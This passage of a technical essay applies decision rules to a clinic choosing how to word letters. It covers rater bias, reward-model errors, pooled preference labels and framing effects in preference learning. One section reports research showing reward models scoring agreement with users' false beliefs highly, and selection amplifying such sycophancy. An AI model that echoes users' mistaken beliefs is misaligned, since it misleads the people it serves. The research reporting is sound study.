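A clinic that maximises expected value needs only the mean of that prior. Suppose the staff think small biases are more likely than large ones, with a probability density that falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at 15 points. The mean bias is then 5 points, so the expected share is 65 per cent. The blunt letter has an expected score of 6.5, and the clinic sends it, accepting a one in nine chance that the tactful letter is better. Under maximin, the clinic scores the blunt letter at a share of 55 per cent, which gives 5.5, and sends the tactful letter instead. A clinic maximising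 expected value switches letters when the average bias exceeds 10 points, while one using maximin switches when the largest plausible bias does.

The neighbourhood should reflect the direction of the bias. The table compares three ranges the clinic might use.

| Neighbourhood | Range of shares (%) | Blunt letter's worst score | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 15 points down | 55–70 | 5.5 | Tactful |
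| Symmetric, radius 15 points | 55–85 | 5.5 | Tactful |
| Symmetric, radius 7.5 points | 62.5–77.5 | 6.25 | Blunt |

Half of the wider symmetric range covers shares above 70 per cent, which the staff think impossible. The narrower symmetric range is as wide as the one-sided range but leaves out half the shares they think possible, so its guarantee of 6.25 does not hold if the bias is more than 7.5 points.

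The wasted half of the range doesn't change the clinic's choice here, but it could with different data. If only 35 per cent of patients had chosen candour, the true share would be between 20 and 35 per cent, and the gentle letter would score at least 6.5. A symmetric range from 20 to 50 per cent lowers the gentle letter's worst score to 5, so maximin selects the tactful letter, which scores 6. The clinic would then send a letter that scores lower than the gentle one at every share the staff consider possible. To avoid this, the clinic can subtract the midpoint of the possible biases from its estimate and draw a symmetric range around the result. In its actual case, a radius of 7.5 points around 62.5 per cent gives exactly the one-sided set.

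### Models of individual raters

With several raters and many questions, an analyst can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in which every question has a hidden true answer and every rater has their own error rates. A computer estimates the true answers from the votes, uses those estimates to calculate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

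A simple version shows why this works. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and make their mistakes independently. Writing $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, raters $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + c_i c_j}{2}$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. It follows that $c_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, so rater 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The other two are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time. (The same figures also fit accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, so the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance.)

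The calculation fails when the raters err together. Suppose all three lean towards the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because it is longer. They agree with each other exactly as often as before, so the model still estimates their accuracies at 90, 80 and 70 per cent. These figures measure how often each rater gives the answer that the raters lean towards, even when that answer is wrong. Their real accuracies are 74, 68 and 62 per cent.

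If we add a fourth rater who ignores length and is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, the model estimates her accuracy at 74 per cent and ranks her third of the four, although she is the best. It underrates her because she disagrees with the others whenever they are wrong together. Quality checks that reward agreement have the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers may rotate between moderating harmful content and ranking AI answers under the same vendors and incentives, which could shift all their judgements in the same direction. A check for agreement would not detect such a shift, but the two researchers have not measured whether it happens.

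Hierarchical models treat raters as draws from a population. Each rater's bias is a population average plus a personal deviation, and the model pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards the average. This gives better estimates of the deviations, but the analyst still has to supply the average, often by setting it to zero. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels can't supply it. In their model, rater $k$ prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

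$$\sigma\bigl(r(y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\delta$ is 1 for answers with a certain trait and 0 for others, and $\theta_k$ is the rater's bias towards the trait. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every answer with the trait, and subtracting $c$ from every rater's bias, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. As long as shared comparisons connect the raters, the labels fix the differences between their biases but never the average.

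Their method, BA-DPO, adds these bias terms to DPO. By default it keeps the trait about as common as it was before training, which treats the raters' shared preference for the trait as entirely bias. The researchers tested it with 60 simulated raters who tended to favour answers signed with certain names. Before training, the smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96 per cent, and BA-DPO to about 55 per cent. Across both models and both kinds of name, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. The researchers also tried Group-DRO, a worst-case method that gives more weight to whichever group of raters the model fits worst. It removed only 4 to 18 per cent, because the groups mostly shared the bias.

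BA-DPO succeeded in this test because the researchers knew that a signature should not affect an answer's quality. They had no such standard for length. On MultiPref's real labels, ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that this result shows how much the length changed, but not whether the new length is right. They call the choice of target normative. The method also corrects only traits that someone has thought to declare.

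### Whether behaviour can reveal values at all

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general argument in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents her values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values.

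Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always does what scores highest | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always does what scores lowest | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
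| Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the values | 0 for everything |

Each explanation needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any other correct explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can be shorter by at most a constant. A patient who asks for candour may want candour, or she may want comfort and always choose the opposite of what she wants. An observer who prefers simpler explanations has little reason to reject the second one.

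One reply is that the constant depends on the programming language. The theorem doesn't prove that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect that it is. Another reply is that people infer each other's values every day. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but say people can do this because they share assumptions about each other, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observers can't infer values without them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed two ways to supply them. The observer can learn a person's biases from tasks where it already knows what she wants, or start from the assumption that she is close to rational.

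The clinic needs assumptions too, but mostly modest ones. Nobody on the staff believes that patients systematically ask for the opposite of what they want, so the staff can use common sense to rule out the most extreme explanations. Common sense is much less useful for deciding whether a bias is 5 points or 12, and the clinic's choice of letter depends on that difference.

### Reward models that share a mistake

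Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as noted earlier, gives no warning of a bias that all its members learn from the labels. If model $k$ gives an answer the score

$$r + c + e_k$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $c$ an error that all the models share and $e_k$ the model's own error, then disagreement measures only the size of $e_k$. Suppose the labels lead ten models to overrate a long answer by 2 points, and their own errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. An answer that deserves 6 gets an average of 8, and the lowest of the ten scores is usually about 7.7. A better answer that deserves 7, and that all the models score correctly, loses whether the developer takes the mean or the minimum.

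Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models from two model families, with 2 to 27 billion weights, all trained on the same preference data. On the controlled pairs for jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the labels. In a sample of the training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one contained jargon. The reward models amplified these weak tendencies, with an average correlation of +0.36 between the traits and the models' preferences.

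These results are averages, so they don't show that all four models failed on the same pairs. But with error rates above one half, combining the models would probably repeat the mistake more often than correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hahami and colleagues cite, also noted that ensemble members can share failure modes.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* provides similar evidence about agreement with false beliefs. The researchers took many factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and the rate was similar for models with different designs. The researchers then sampled several answers per question and kept the one with the highest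 reward. As they sampled more answers, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Training can greatly magnify a small shared bias. Ferrara and colleagues show that if a bias adds $c$ to the reward for answers with a certain trait, training multiplies the odds of an answer with the trait, compared with the same answer without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting system. With $c = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a trait that the starting system shows half the time would appear 88 per cent of the time.

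Developers need information from outside the labels to correct an error that raters share. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with more of the trait always lost, and the models' rate of conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests having different people write the prompts and judge the answers. A person who judges answers to her own prompt may favour whichever one shares her misconception, so separate raters might reward agreement less, though the paper presents this as a conjecture.

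### When patients want different letters

Now suppose the clinic knows for certain that 70 per cent of patients want candour. It still sends the blunt letter if it maximises the average, but it sends the tactful one if it applies maximin *over patients*, because the tactful letter gives everyone 6 points and the blunt letter gives 30 per cent of them nothing.

The second clinic has no uncertainty about $w$, so its choice rests on a claim about fairness rather than on caution. It holds that one patient's loss of 6 points matters more than another's gain of 4. When patients disagree, the blunt letter leaves three in ten of them with nothing, and collecting more labels doesn't change that. If the clinic were instead unsure about $w$, only one of the possible values would be true, and nobody would be harmed under the others.

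The clinic can also give unhappy patients extra weight without letting them alone decide which letter it sends. If it averages the square roots of patients' scores, the blunt letter gets $0.7 \times \sqrt{10} = 2.2$ and the tactful letter gets $\sqrt{6} = 2.4$, so it sends the tactful one. If 99 per cent of patients wanted candour, the clinic would send the blunt letter under the square-root rule but not under maximin over patients.

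When people disagree, the clinic may be able to avoid the conflict by asking each patient which letter she wants. If patients make no mistakes, everyone gets 10 points, and if they choose the wrong letter 10 per cent of the time, the average is 9, still well above the average for any single letter.

Developers of AI systems that serve many users with one model have applied maximin over groups of raters. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts raters into groups according to their labels, fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$, and solves

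$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]$$

where π is the trained system's policy. They reported win rates that were on average more than 16 per cent better than those of ordinary RLHF, and an improvement of over 33 per cent for minority groups, with no loss for the majority. Group-robust preference optimisation, which Shyam Ramesh and colleagues proposed in the same year, starts from known groups and needs no reward model. It trains on the DPO loss of the worst-fitted group by repeatedly raising the weight of groups with high losses. In their experiments this lowered the loss for the worst-served group.

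Finding the groups from the labels can be difficult, even when it is correct to assume that raters differ in type. Ferrara and colleagues tried a related method on their 60 simulated raters, who belonged to three classes of 20, and it put 54 to 58 of them into a single group.

A minimum over groups also compares one group's score with another's, so the missing zero and unit matter again. Using losses instead of scores avoids the choice of zero, but a group's loss can be high because its labels are noisy rather than because the model neglects it. If one group makes mistakes on 10 per cent of clear-cut questions, the lowest average loss any model can reach on its labels is 0.33. For a group that makes mistakes on 30 per cent, it is 0.61. A rule that prioritises the group with the highest loss may keep concentrating on the second group even after the model has learned everything it can from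 that group's labels.

### What pooled labels measure

Most developers pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the fitted scores then follow the Borda count mentioned earlier, which counts wins but doesn't record how much people care. Suppose 55 per cent of patients want candour and everyone compares all three letters without mistakes.

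| Letter | Average score | Share of comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.5 | 55 |
| Tactful | 6.0 | 50 |
| Gentle | 4.5 | 45 |

The tactful letter has the highest average score, but the reward model ranks the blunt letter first. In this example, the Borda count favours the blunt letter whenever more than half of patients want candour, while the average score favours it only when more than 60 per cent do. A clinic that has pooled labels but no scores can therefore send the wrong letter even if nobody is biased and the sample is huge.

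Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer option A to option B by 1 point, and the rest prefer B by 10 points. On average, people prefer B by 2.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 70 per cent choose A about 73 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so A wins 51 per cent of comparisons and the reward model ranks it first. If the minority preferred B even more strongly, the loss would grow but the labels would hardly change. The paper also shows that, when the features of the comparisons follow a Gaussian distribution, ordinary fitting weights each person by how unpredictable their choices are, so people with strong views count least.

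Their remedy, the *sign estimator*, replaces the usual logistic loss with a count of wrong predictions, so it is fitted to match the majority's choice on each pair, regardless of the size of the majority. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For linear scores, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. Counting mistakes gives a loss function with flat steps, which is hard to minimise, so the researchers use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

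The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 people simulated by a language model from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people gave their preferences on 43,834 pairs of AI answers. Compared with ordinary fitting, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The researchers also tried sorting people into groups first. Using two groups gave better results than ordinary fitting, but using three or five made the results worse again. The sign estimator did better than all of these.

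The symmetry condition is essential, and the example with options A and B violates it. A majority chooses A there, so the sign estimator also ranks A first. It would also send the blunt letter when 55 per cent of patients want candour, even though those patients gain 4 points from it and the others lose 6. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no method can recover average utility from such comparisons. If the clinic suspects that a minority cares more than the majority, it has to ask patients how much they care, and then decide how to compare one patient's answer with another's.

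### Telling bias from disagreement

The repeat, wording and group tests described earlier can show that raters are consistent and that groups differ, but not whether the people in a group are mistaken about what they want. To find that out, the clinic has to observe what happens when those people get what they said they wanted.

The clinic could send each patient in a sample one of the two letters at random, then ask her to rate it. Suppose patients rate the letter they really want at 10 and its opposite at 0. If the 70 per cent who chose candour all want it, those among them who receive the blunt letter will give it an average of 10. If only 58 per cent of all patients want candour and another 12 per cent chose it by mistake, the average will be about 8.3, and the clinic would lower its estimate of $w$. In both cases, patients who chose softness would rate the blunt letter at 0, and the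 clinic should not correct for this disagreement. The test relies on the normative assumption that a patient's later rating is a better guide to her values than her earlier choice.

Treating disagreement as error can silence a minority. Suppose the clinic asks ten questions about how directly doctors should speak and fits the Dawid–Skene model, which allows one true answer per question. Patients in the minority who consistently want softer speech will seem wrong nearly every time. The model then counts their votes as evidence against softer speech, because when someone is almost always wrong, the opposite of their answer is probably right.

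The reverse mistake is to treat shared error as disagreement and protect the worst-off group. Suppose two equally large age groups choose candour 78 and 62 per cent of the time. The blunt letter scores 6.2 in the worse group, so a clinic that applies maximin to the two groups' averages sends it. If a bias of 12 points inflates both figures, the true shares are 66 and 50 per cent, and the blunt letter scores only 5 in the worse group. Applying maximin to the groups did not protect against an error present in both averages, just as Group-DRO left most of the shared bias in place.

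A single neighbourhood can also hide the distinction. Ahmed and colleagues, in their work on Nash learning, say that the same neighbourhood of preference probabilities can represent either error from having few labels or variation between groups of people. The two need different radii, because with 10,000 labels a small radius covers the sampling error, but patients still disagree as much as before. If the clinic enlarges the radius until the tactful letter wins, it has decided in favour of the minority, although it appears only to have adjusted a statistical setting.

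The clinic can separate the two questions by deciding how to combine patients' scores before it deals with its uncertainty about $w$. Under the square-root rule, the blunt letter is better only if more than 77 per cent of patients want candour. The staff believe the true share is between 55 and 70 per cent, so the clinic sends the tactful letter under both expected value and maximin. If it uses the plain average instead, the letter it sends still depends on whether it applies expected value or maximin.

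## Preferences that change with the framing of the question

A patient's answer may depend on the wording of the question. Suppose a clinic randomly divides its patients into two groups of several thousand. It asks one group, "Do you want your doctor to be completely honest with you?", and 80 per cent choose candour. It asks the other, "Do you want your doctor to tell you all the bad news at once?", and 45 per cent choose candour. Chance can't explain a gap of 35 points between groups this large.

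| Letter | Score, honesty wording | Score, bad-news wording | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Tactful | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Gentle | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |

Maximin over the two wordings selects the tactful letter, and minimax regret selects the blunt one. To maximise expected value, the clinic needs a weight π for the honesty wording. The blunt letter then scores $4.5 + 3.5\pi$, which exceeds the tactful letter's 6 if π is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. More labels would not help the clinic estimate π, and it first has to decide what π is the probability of.

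### How much wording changes answers

The best-known example is from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programmes A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A and only 22 per cent of the second chose C.

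*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. In the experiments that showed the two versions to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. On a standard conversion, this would raise the share of people choosing one of two options from 39 to 61 per cent. The effect is about 1.2 for the original disease problem and about 0.9 for the clinic's two wordings, both well above the average.

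The true average is probably smaller than 0.50. Small experiments with weak effects were scarce in the data, and many results lay just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had filtered the results. After McDonald and colleagues filled in 93 results that they estimated to be missing, the average fell to 0.22, equivalent to a shift from 45 to 55 per cent. This correction is rough, because it assumes that unfiltered results would be spread symmetrically around the average, and the effects varied widely between experiments. But even an effect of 0.22 could change which letter the clinic sends, because if it were centred on 60 per cent, one wording would give about 65 per cent and the other about 55.

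These averages don't show how many individuals would change their answers. In the disease problem, the 50-point gap means at least half of the students would have switched programmes under the other description. The share could be as high as 94 per cent if some would have switched against the overall trend. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating the difference between the two groups' percentages as the share of people whose judgement the frame changes.

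The evidence on labels for training AI systems is thinner. The studies of rewording and response format described earlier did not randomly assign people to wordings. A related meta-analysis, *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), pooled 97 effects from 9,672 participants who read moral dilemmas in their native language or a foreign one. People leaned slightly more towards utilitarian answers in a foreign language (an effect of 0.23). In dilemmas without direct personal harm, the effect was 0.27 when people answered on a scale with several points and only 0.05 when they chose between two answers.

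One possible reason is that a two-way choice changes only when a person's preference crosses the midpoint, while a scale also records smaller shifts. If so, developers who collect only pairwise labels may miss some framing effects. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the result, because Zhu and colleagues compared published studies that had used one format or the other.

### A true preference behind both answers

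On the most familiar view, each patient has a true preference, and at least one of the wordings distorts it. McDonald and colleagues describe an argument of this kind about moral judgement. If two descriptions of an act are equivalent in every way that matters morally, and a person approves of the act under one but not the other, at least one of her judgements is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

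Many behavioural economists similarly treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes this approach as an attempt to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

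On this view, the frame is a bias that the clinic can put in its model. The two shares are $w + s_H$ and $w + s_B$, where $s_H$ and $s_B$ are the shifts that the honesty and bad-news wordings cause. The labels show that $s_H - s_B$ is 35 points, which leaves $w$ undetermined. Suppose the clinic gives the shifts independent Gaussian priors with means of zero and standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_B$, and starts with a flat prior for $w$. Its estimate is then a weighted average of the two shares, with a weight on the honesty wording of

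$$\pi = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

If the staff expect both wordings to distort answers equally, π is one half, the estimate is 62.5 per cent and the blunt letter has the higher expected value. If they expect the honesty wording to shift answers about 16 per cent more than the bad-news wording does, π falls below 43 per cent and the tactful letter has the higher expected value. Such a fine comparison would be hard to defend.

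The approach works best when there is a standard of correctness outside people's answers. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier, and it seems safe to call this a mistake because they would rather pay less for the same energy. The clinic has no comparable standard for deciding whether a patient should want candour.

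### Preferences that people construct as they answer

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the early 1970s that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. They later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent, instead of recalling one they already hold.

Two experiments that Infante and colleagues describe fit this account. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference between the prices is hard to justify, but that doesn't make either one correct. In the other experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose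 in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

If a patient has no view on candour until the clinic asks, there may be no true share $w$ to assign probabilities to. The staff could state odds that $w$ is above 60 per cent, but nobody could ever check whether it is. Adding a prior for the framing shift would not help, because the shift is defined relative to the true share.

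Maximin has the same problem, because its guarantee also depends on there being true values. A defender could drop the claim that one of the wordings reveals the truth. Maximin would then select the letter whose lowest rating across the sets of answers is highest. That may be a reasonable aim for an organisation that wants to justify its decision to patients, but it no longer protects against an error in an estimate.

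The clinic can also define $w$ as something it could observe, such as the share of patients who would choose candour after an hour's conversation with a nurse, or the share who would rate the blunt letter higher a month after receiving it. Both shares would exist even if patients construct their preferences, so the clinic could assign probabilities to their possible values and test those probabilities on a sample. The two shares might differ, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

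People may also construct only part of what they express. A patient who has always hated having information withheld may choose candour however the question is worded, while another forms a preference only when asked. The clinic could then look for the preferences that stay the same when the wording changes.

### Choices that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge what is better for someone without asking what she truly prefers. They rely only on choices that do not conflict. The method has four steps:

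1. Describe each choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where $X$ is the set of options and $d$ is the frame.
2. Decide which situations count as guides to welfare, and call the collection of these situations $G$.
3. Record which options the person would be willing to choose in each situation.
4. Say that $x$ is *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x P^* y$, if she never chooses $y$ in any situation in $G$ where $x$ is also available.

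If, under either wording, a patient never chooses the gentle letter when she could have the blunt one, then the blunt letter is better for her. If she chooses the blunt letter under the honesty wording and the gentle one under the bad-news wording, the relation doesn't rank them or rate them as equally good. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity.

Separating the frame from the options requires judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice for the person. A car stays red or green whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The wording of the clinic's survey affects how a patient chooses but is not part of what she experiences when the letter arrives, so it belongs to the frame. The wording of the letter belongs to the option, because the patient will read it.

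The relation $P^*$ can never contain a cycle. Suppose a patient unambiguously chose blunt over tactful, tactful over gentle, and gentle over blunt. Offered all three letters, she would have to choose one, but she never chooses any of them when a certain one of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that $P^*$ ranks as many pairs of options as possible without ever ranking an available alternative above an option the person chose in $G$.

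When a person's choices within each frame fit a utility function $u_d$, and every set of options can occur in every frame, the relation has a simple form:

$$x P^* y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_d(x) > u_d(y) \text{ for every } d$$

This is close to Manski's test for dropping an action, with frames in place of possible values. It settles only the easy comparisons. Each extra frame can only make the test harder to pass, so the relation ranks fewer options as $G$ grows. But if framing effects are small, the relation gives nearly the same ranking as ordinary welfare economics.

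The relation doesn't determine which letter the clinic should use. When a decision affects many people, Bernheim and Rangel rule out an option only if everyone unambiguously chooses the same alternative over it. Some patients will ask for candour under both wordings and others for softness under both, so none of the three letters is ruled out. The clinic still needs a way to weigh one patient's interests against another's.

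### Patients who would give the same answer to both wordings

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's relation to individuals, an observer needs to know how each person would choose in several frames, but usually each person answers only once, as at the clinic. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show that, under four conditions, group averages can still reveal the preferences of people whose choices don't depend on the frame.

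| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The frame does not change what people prefer | Patients learn something relevant from the wording |
| Frame exogeneity | Who sees which frame is unrelated to how they would answer | Nurses use the honesty wording with patients who seem tough |
| Consistency principle | People who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option | Patients overestimate their toughness under both wordings |
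| Frame monotonicity | The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction | "Completely honest" sounds ominous to some patients and puts them off candour |

Under these conditions, a patient who chooses softness despite the honesty wording would also choose it under the bad-news wording. So 20 per cent of patients consistently want softness. By the same reasoning, the 45 per cent who choose candour despite the bad-news wording consistently want candour. The remaining 35 per cent follow the wording. Among the consistent patients, the share who want candour is

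$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + (1 - 0.80)} \approx 0.69$$

This differs from the 62.5 per cent the clinic would get by averaging the two wordings, because patients who follow the wording pull the average towards 50 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that this difference can matter in a referendum. With these figures, a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority would fail if officials randomly gave each wording to half the voters, but would pass among consistent voters alone.

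The clinic might decide that only consistent patients have preferences worth counting, and send the blunt letter. That would be hard to defend, because the other 35 per cent will receive letters too. If those patients also have true preferences, and a share $q$ of them want candour, then

$$w = 0.45 + 0.35q$$

The blunt letter has a higher average score than the tactful one when $q$ is above 43 per cent. This is the same threshold as before, because $q$ takes the place of the weight π. Under Goldin and Reck's conditions, the weight on the honesty wording is therefore the share of wording-followers who really want candour. We can't infer this share from their answers, because they all choose candour under one wording and softness under the other.

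Without further assumptions, $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so $w$ lies between 45 and 80 per cent. If the wording can move patients in opposite directions, the range widens to between 25 and 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck note that in that case most people could choose one option in every observed frame even though most prefer the other.

The clinic could estimate $q$ by assuming that wording-followers want the same as similar patients who answer consistently. Suppose half of all patients have had a serious diagnosis before. Among them, 90 per cent choose candour under the honesty wording and 80 per cent under the bad-news wording. Among the rest, the shares are 70 and 10 per cent. The overall figures are still 80 and 45 per cent, but 89 per cent of consistent patients with a previous diagnosis choose candour, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. If each figure holds for its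 whole group, the estimate for $w$ is 57 per cent, so the clinic would send the tactful letter. The simple figure of 69 per cent was too high because most wording-followers had never had a serious diagnosis.

Another approach is to change how easily the wording sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call a tool for doing this a *decision quality instrument*. Suppose the clinic gives some patients more time, and the shares become 76 and 52 per cent. The share of patients who consistently support candour rises from 45 to 52 per cent, and the share who consistently support softness rises from 20 to 24 per cent. Of the 11 per cent who became consistent, 7 in 11, or 64 per cent, want candour. This is above 43 per cent, but the clinic still has to make an assumption about what the 24 per cent who follow the wording even with more time want.

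Goldin and Reck applied their methods to employees whose firm either enrolled them in a pension plan by default or required them to sign up. They found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to join. Consistent people can therefore be a poor guide to everyone else's preferences. One reason may be that people with more at stake make the effort to resist the frame. If patients who want candour care about it more than other patients care about softness, they will be overrepresented among consistent patients.

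Random mistakes can also distort the calculation, because they look like deliberate choices against the frame. If patients choose the wrong option by mistake 10 per cent of the time, the corrected shares are 87.5 and 43.75 per cent, and the share of consistent patients who want candour rises from 69 to 78 per cent.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that a true preference lies behind inconsistent choices. They argue that economists who try to recover one treat a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody offers a psychological account of the inner agent. Economists assume that it exists and has consistent preferences.

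The objection is strongest where better reasoning would not settle what someone prefers. Someone choosing a snack for next week may know that she is hungry now and won't eat it until then. It would be odd for her choice to depend on the time of day, but she can't work out from this whether to choose an apple or a chocolate bar. Similarly, a patient with full information and perfect logic could want either candour or softness. The clinic therefore can't find the size of the framing shift by working out what a rational patient would say.

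Infante and colleagues also examine Sunstein and Thaler's argument about a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. Sunstein and Thaler write that these customers "lack well-formed preferences", so the manager can't avoid influencing them. Yet their later book, *Nudge*, recommends policies that make people better off by their own judgement. If the customers' judgements change with the arrangement of the food, the manager still needs a way to decide which judgement to respect.

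In *On the Econ within*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who was one target of the criticism, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that the idea of recovering true preferences does not require an inner agent. His account uses structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it leaves the clinic's problem unsolved, because a patient could make her attitudes consistent either by always choosing candour or by always choosing softness.

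*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework against Sugden's version of the criticism. Bernheim and Rangel's relation refers only to choices, so it doesn't need hidden preferences. This defence is convincing for patients who answer consistently. For the 35 per cent whose answers change with the wording, the relation avoids assuming an inner agent only by giving the clinic no ranking.

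In defending his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that most normative behavioural economics still relies on an inner agent. He thinks people's opportunities to choose matter more fundamentally than their welfare. On that view, the clinic should let each patient choose her own letter.

Individual choice still scores well when the wording sways some patients. If the clinic asks with the honesty wording, the 65 per cent who are consistent get the letter they want, as do the wording-followers who really want candour. The average score is $6.5 + 3.5q$, which is at least half a point more than sending everyone the tactful letter and always 2 points more than sending everyone the blunt one. With the bad-news wording, the average is also at least 6.5. Asking each patient therefore scores higher than sending everyone the tactful letter, whatever the wording-followers want, provided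 that Goldin and Reck's four conditions hold. The clinic has to settle $q$ only if it must send everyone the same letter.

### How an extra wording can change the decision

If the clinic does need a single letter, it can use maximin without assigning weights to the wordings, but the result depends on which wordings the clinic has tried. The table compares the rules as the clinic adds wordings, using equal weights for expected value.

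| Share choosing candour under each wording (%) | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 65 | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |
| 80, 45 | Tactful | Blunt | Blunt |
| 80, 45, 35 | Tactful | Tactful | Tactful |
| 95, 80, 45, 35 | Tactful | Blunt | Blunt |

The tactful letter scores 6 under every wording, so once maximin selects it, no further wording can reverse the decision. A member of staff who favours the tactful letter can therefore secure it with a single wording that brings support for candour below 60 per cent. Under minimax regret, new wordings can reverse the decision either way. If a wording yields 35 per cent support, the blunt letter has a shortfall of 3 and the clinic switches to the tactful letter, but if another yields 95 per cent, the tactful letter has a shortfall of 3.5 and the clinic switches back.

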